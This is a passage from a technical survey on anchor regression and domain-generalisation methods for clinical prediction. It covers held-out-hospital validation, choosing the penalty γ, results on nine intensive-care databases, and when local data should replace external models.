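Saengkyongam and colleagues tested Rep4Ex only on simulated data. With 1,000 observations, ten predictors and two or four features, the recovered features explained nearly all the variance of the true ones when the anchor's effect was strong. Ordinary and variational autoencoders did much worse.

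The main prediction test used 10,000 observations with two, four or ten anchors between −1 and 1 for training, and anchor values between −3 and −1 for testing. Rep4Ex had far lower errors than a network that predicted Y from the anchors, and about the same errors as a version that used the true features. The comparison network was unlikely to predict well, because the relation between Y and A inside the training range does not determine the relation outside it.

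The theorem requires X to be an exact function of the features, without measurement noise. In simulations with one anchor, Rep4Ex still extrapolated well when the noise was moderate. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) models noise in X, but considers interventions on the features instead of the anchor.

### Later work

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove an extrapolation result for environment-level interventions. Suppose each environment applies a known combination of perturbations, such as switching off certain genes, and each perturbation adds its own vector to the features. The training data then determine the distribution of X under any new combination whose difference from the reference is a linear combination of the differences seen in training. Data on perturbing each of two genes alone are therefore enough to predict the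 effect of perturbing both, but not the effect of perturbing a third gene. The third gene's effect remains unknown even if the training data determine the features completely, because the data contain no information about how perturbing that gene would shift them.

*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) places this result and Rep4Ex among guarantees for specific structural regimes and gives a more general condition. Models that match under the observed conditions also match under a new one exactly when certain identities that hold under the observed conditions also hold under the new one. This clarifies what an analyst has to assume to extrapolate distributions, but it does not bound prediction error.

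*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, also from 2026, avoids learned features. Its nonlinear experiment trains a network with eight hidden units directly on the paper's reweighting penalty, replacing the penalty's indicator function with a smooth approximation that becomes steeper during training. The method therefore does not depend on recovering φ*, but its guarantee concerns reweightings of the training data, not additive shifts of a stated size. Neither of these 2026 papers extends CIRRL's theorem to features that are only approximately correct.

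## Testing an anchor-penalised model on environments left out of training

With a nonlinear predictor, or with features that are only approximately right, the training objective no longer bounds the error at a new hospital. The user has to estimate that error by leaving some hospitals out of training and measuring the prediction error on them. Linear models need the same test, because nobody can confirm in advance that the shifts at a new hospital will be additive and in the directions the linear guarantee covers.

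### Holding out whole environments

Each test must leave out a whole environment, here a hospital, because a random split of patients puts the same hospitals in both the training and validation data. Least squares (γ = 1) has the lowest average error on data from those hospitals, so validating on a random split favours a γ near 1, regardless of how well the model predicts at other hospitals.

1. *Define environments by the intended use.* If the model will go to new hospitals, hold out hospitals, and keep all the data from one hospital together.

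2. *Set the most unusual environments aside* before fitting anything. Choose them by known differences, such as the age of the patients or how often staff record measurements.

3. *Leave out each remaining environment in turn.* Train on the others with γ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and with several strengths of ordinary regularisation. Compute the error on the environment left out.

4. *Plot each environment's error against γ*, as a ratio to its error at γ = 1. Report the average, the worst environment and the number of environments that got worse. For confidence intervals, resample whole patients, because records from the same patient are not independent.

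5. *Choose γ by a rule written down beforehand*, such as the lowest average error.

6. *Refit on all the remaining environments and predict once for those set aside.* Compare the result with the same model at γ = 1 and with a model trained on the target's own data.

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, recommend that last comparison and call the model trained on the target environment an oracle. They trained a sepsis model on one American intensive-care database, eICU, and tested it on another, MIMIC-IV. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV. A model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 there, a gap that comparing the first model's two scores would not reveal.

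### Reading the curve

The first worked example, with X = A + H and Y = H + ε, shows what we can learn from the shape of the curve. Anchor regression sets b = 1/(1 + γ), and the table gives its error in four possible test environments.

| γ | No shift | X shifted by 2 | X shifted by 8 | H shifted by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 17.25 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 4.20 | 7.40 |
| 16 | 1.89 | 1.90 | 2.11 | 9.86 |
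| 64 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 10.69 |

A U-shaped curve suggests a moderate shift in a direction that the anchor covers. In this example, the minimum is at the square of the shift's size, so a shift of 2 puts it at γ = 4. If the curve is still falling at the largest γ, the shift is large and the grid should include larger values.

A curve may rise because the environment hardly shifted or because it shifted in a direction that the training environments never moved in. The oracle can help to tell these cases apart. Its error here is 1 in both, so the error of least squares is only 0.25 higher than the oracle's without a shift, but 2.5 higher when H shifts.

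A flat curve is the least informative result. The training hospitals may already have equal mean residuals, or a large network may have memorised its training data, and in either case the penalty has no effect. The model can still be very wrong, like the quadratic fit in the earlier counterexample, which is the same for every positive γ.

### Nine intensive-care databases

Londschien and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on 400,000 patients and 10 million observations, in what they describe as the largest application of anchor regression so far. The four tasks were to predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and the logarithms of lactate 4 hours ahead and creatinine 24 hours ahead. The anchor was the database label.

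They designated three of the nine databases as truly out of distribution. PICdb comes from a children's hospital in China, the Zigong database contains only patients with a suspected infection, and NWICU, from hospitals around Chicago, has sparser records. Models tested on these three were trained on all six core databases, and models tested on a core database were trained on the other five.

The table shows how much a γ above 1 reduced the squared error for creatinine. A dash means Londschien and colleagues report no gain.

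| Database left out | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| PICdb (set aside) | about 3% | 1–3% |
| Zigong (set aside) | – | 1–3% |
| NWICU (set aside) | about 1% | – |
| SICdb, Austria | – | 1–3% |
| eICU, United States | about 1% | small |
| MIMIC-III, United States | about 1% | small |
| HiRID, Switzerland | about 1% | – |
| AUMCdb, Netherlands | – | – |
| MIMIC-IV, United States | – | – |

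The linear and boosted models agree on PICdb and on the two databases where neither gained, but differ on much of the rest. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on the model as well as the hospital, and results from the linear version may not hold for the boosted one.

For kidney injury, the anchor penalty raised boosted trees' area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC), a common measure for rare events, by about 4 per cent on PICdb and about 1 per cent on some other databases. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty also helped on some databases, often the ones set aside.

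The design makes these gains look somewhat better than a user should expect. They are the gains at a suitable γ, which a user would have to choose without outcomes from the target. Every curve includes γ = 1, so its best point can never show a loss. The test sets, 15 per cent of each database, are also small for the unusual hospitals. For creatinine they contain roughly 760 patients from PICdb and 270 from Zigong, so a gain of 1 to 3 per cent there needs a confidence interval.

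MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital, before and after it changed its record system in 2008. A model tested on one has trained on the other, so the gain on MIMIC-III shows robustness to different years, software and patients, but not to a new hospital.

### Whether a gain of 1 per cent matters

Error varies far more between databases than it does with γ within any one of them. Some patients are harder to predict than others, so the largest error in these data does not mark the largest shift. It would if noise were equal everywhere, as linear theory assumes. In a table of raw errors, the noisiest hospital would appear to be the worst case. AuPRC is also hard to compare across databases, because random guessing gives an AuPRC equal to the event's prevalence, which for circulatory failure ranges from 1.2 per cent in PICdb to 17.8 per cent in eICU.

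Londschien and colleagues therefore express the external model's error as the number of target patients a local model needs to reach the same error. To find this number, they train local models on 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target and repeat this for 20 random draws. A small number means that the target is very different from the training data.

On this scale, some gains of about 1 per cent are substantial. For creatinine, a local model needs around twice as many patients to match the penalised model as to match the unpenalised one. This holds for boosted trees on MIMIC-III and for linear models on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. It happens because learning curves flatten, and if doubling the number of local patients lowers the error by only 1 per cent, a 1 per cent gain is equivalent to doubling them.

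On PICdb, by contrast, fewer than 100 local patients are enough to match any of the external models. The learning curve is steep at that point, so the penalty's gain, though the largest in percentage terms, is equivalent to adding only a few local patients. Londschien and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty helps most on the most dissimilar databases therefore holds for PICdb, the clearest case, in percentage terms, but is less well supported when they convert the gains into numbers of patients. A hospital like PICdb's would benefit much more from collecting data on 100 of its own patients than from tuning γ.

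### Choosing γ alongside ordinary regularisation

Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation on the core databases usually selected a γ between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider this range reasonable for another core database but too small for the three databases set aside.

Their summary statistics suggest why. The average log creatinine is between 0.12 and 0.27 in the core databases but −0.38 in PICdb, because children have much lower creatinine than adults. With the core databases weighted equally, PICdb's squared distance from the core average is about 100 times the average squared distance among the core databases. This compares only outcome means, not the structural shift that γ refers to, but it shows how little can be learned from the core databases about a shift of that size.

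Choosing γ by the worst database instead of the average would suit the method's purpose better, but the databases are hard to compare because they differ in noise. Measuring each database's error relative to its error at γ = 1 would partly solve this. For classification, Londschien and colleagues choose γ by the negative log-likelihood, because AuPRC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Adding a constant to every score at a hospital changes neither AuPRC nor AUROC, so a test that reports only ranking metrics can miss the improvement the anchor penalty is designed to produce.

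The best γ also depends on λ, the strength of the elastic-net penalty on the size of the linear models' coefficients. When λ rose tenfold, the best γ fell roughly tenfold for both creatinine and lactate. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation. The pattern means that the minimum of the curve does not measure the size of the shift, and that a γ derived from prior knowledge of the shift could be wrong by a factor of ten.

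Some of the gain may be plain shrinkage, since both penalties can reduce the coefficients. The fair baseline is therefore γ = 1 with its own best λ. The results for boosted trees were noisier, with no clear trade-off of this kind.

### Which variables can serve as the anchor

Linear theory requires an anchor that no other variable in the model causes. Londschien and colleagues tested this requirement by replacing the database label with three alternatives:

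- the database combined with admission type, insurance, ward and year;
- the patient's diagnosis codes;
- the patient's identity.

Staff usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on the patient's condition and violate the requirement. Yet for lactate, with every choice of anchor, some γ above 1 improved the linear model's performance on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. Results for boosted trees were similar but noisier. Londschien and colleagues infer that the method tolerates some violations.

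A less encouraging possibility is that all the anchors worked because they contain some of the information in the database label. Two of the six core databases, AUMCdb and HiRID, have no diagnosis codes, and coding practice probably differs among the others, so the codes partly reveal the database. Patient identity reveals it completely, so a penalty on each patient's mean residual also penalises the mean residual of the patient's database. A sharper test would use an endogenous anchor that is unrelated to the database, for example by comparing only patients within one database.

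Until someone runs that test, the database or hospital label is the natural first choice of anchor for predicting at new hospitals. The theory supports this choice, and the label has enough observations per level for a large γ to take effect. With patient identity as the anchor, the core databases have only about eight lactate observations per level, which limits the effective γ if the residuals are independent.

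### How far nine databases can be generalised

The sample size for a claim about new hospitals is the number of environments, not the number of patients. If the penalty had helped on all nine databases, and these were a random sample of hospitals, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the share of hospitals it harms would still be 28 per cent. With only the three databases set aside, the limit would be 63 per cent. The databases are not a random sample, because they come from institutions in Europe, the United States and China with the resources to publish their records.

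Held-out tests also cover only the shifts that happened to occur in the data, whereas the linear theorem covers every shift in its robustness set. A model can do well in nine held-out environments and still have a very large error in a tenth that shifts in a new direction. For the same reason, a good result does not establish that the model has found causal or stable relations. A model can rely on a local habit, such as which tests doctors order when they suspect sepsis, and still predict well in every held-out hospital if they all share that habit.

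Reusing the held-out environments weakens the test further. Londschien and colleagues kept the three unusual databases out of training in the main comparisons, but plotted the results on them for many values of γ, several anchors and several levels of regularisation. This is suitable for studying the method, but a user who chose the best settings from those plots would need data from another, unused hospital to estimate the chosen model's error.

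### Studies in which plain training is hard to beat

Domain generalisation methods, which aim to predict well in unseen environments, have a poor record against plain training on pooled data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight such methods with plain training on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks under equal conditions. No method beat the average accuracy of plain training by more than one percentage point under any of the three procedures they used to choose the settings.

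The procedure for choosing settings affected accuracy more than the training method did. The table shows the percentage accuracies of plain training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on Colored MNIST, the digit task with a misleading colour.

| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
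| Images from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM had a large advantage only when its settings were chosen using test data, which a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing them by leaving out environments worked poorly here, partly because there were only two training environments, so each trial trained on one. An anchor penalty cannot work with a single environment, and the procedure above is unreliable with two or three.

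Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five methods on four intensive-care databases, using neural networks to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. No method consistently beat plain training. V-REx raised the AUROC for kidney injury on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it on the other three databases. GroupDRO was never significantly worse than plain training and was significantly better in two of twelve comparisons, though at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Training on several databases helped more, and usually did about as well as the best single source. The published version appeared in 2024 as *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*.

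Londschien and colleagues present their result as a rare success in the same setting. This overstates the contrast, since their penalty also helps on some databases and not on others, with gains of a few per cent. They used more databases, different tasks and different models, and compared their penalised models with the same models at γ = 1, not with GroupDRO or V-REx. Their results support trying an anchor penalty, but don't show that it is better than the methods that failed elsewhere.

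More recent work has mostly confirmed that plain training is hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that this was also true on WILDS, a collection of realistic shifts, and in federated learning, where institutions train a model without pooling their data. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. They describe the gains over plain training as marginal and found that the ranking of methods changed from task to task. One method led on several kitchen-video comparisons and came last on motor faults. The gain was more than marginal on the motor data, where the best method reached 78.2 per cent accuracy and plain training reached 69.9. Even there, most of the gap remained, since a model trained on the target reached 99.9 per cent.

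Other researchers blame the benchmarks. If a test environment broke the misleading correlations, models that rely on them would do better in the training environments and worse in the test environment. But on most benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the test environment. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. A later version of the paper recommends data from natural interventions such as a pandemic, and the New York taxi data are of this kind. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that the environments in standard benchmarks are poorly separated and that large pretrained models may already have been trained on the test images.

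This criticism fits an earlier clinical benchmark, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). In that benchmark, domain generalization methods significantly outperformed standard training only when the artificial misleading correlation was extreme, and even then they did poorly compared with a model that ignored the correlation.

Averages can also hide harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which more accurate models did worse, and some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the test data. Such a search is bound to favour these subsets, but their size is a good reason to report errors by hospital and by patient group.

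The best method also differs between benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, advise practitioners to follow the benchmark most similar to their own problem. For someone with data from several hospitals, that is usually a test on some of those hospitals, left out of training.

### When the new hospital has some data

A few outcomes from the target can help more than any choice of γ. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the number of target patients available.

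1. *Use the external model as it is.* With very few local patients, refitting adds more noise than information.

2. *Refit the external model on local data.* For boosted trees, this means updating the leaf values. For linear models, it means minimising

 Σᵢ (yᵢ − bᵀxᵢ)² + α‖b − b_source‖²

 over the local patients, where b_source contains the external coefficients. A large α keeps b close to them, and cross-validation on the local patients chooses α.

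3. *Train on local data alone.* With enough patients, the external data no longer help.

With boosted trees, a model trained only on local data needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the external model on five of the six core databases. Refitting remained useful beyond that point, and the external data stopped helping at about 10,000 to 50,000 patients. On SICdb and the three unusual databases, the local model generally needed fewer patients to match the external one, down to about 100 for creatinine and lactate on PICdb. Some of the upper figures are extrapolations, because several databases have fewer than 20,000 patients for a given task.

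Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, found a broadly similar order with neural networks on three databases. With up to 8,000 local stays, retraining an external model on the local data did best. With 8,000 to 32,000, domain adaptation did best, which trains on both sources while making their features statistically similar. With more than 32,000, pooling all the data gave the best AUROC and local data alone gave the best AUPRC. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* likewise found external data useful only when local data were scarce. It also found that logistic regression and additive models transferred between hospitals more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, so a linear anchor model belongs in the comparison even if trees perform better on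 the training hospitals.

These boundaries depend on the external model as well as on the hospital. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* introduced ICareFM, a large model trained on many intensive-care databases. According to CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna, a version of ICareFM adapted to a German hospital did better than local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. By the boundaries above, external data should no longer have helped with that many local stays.
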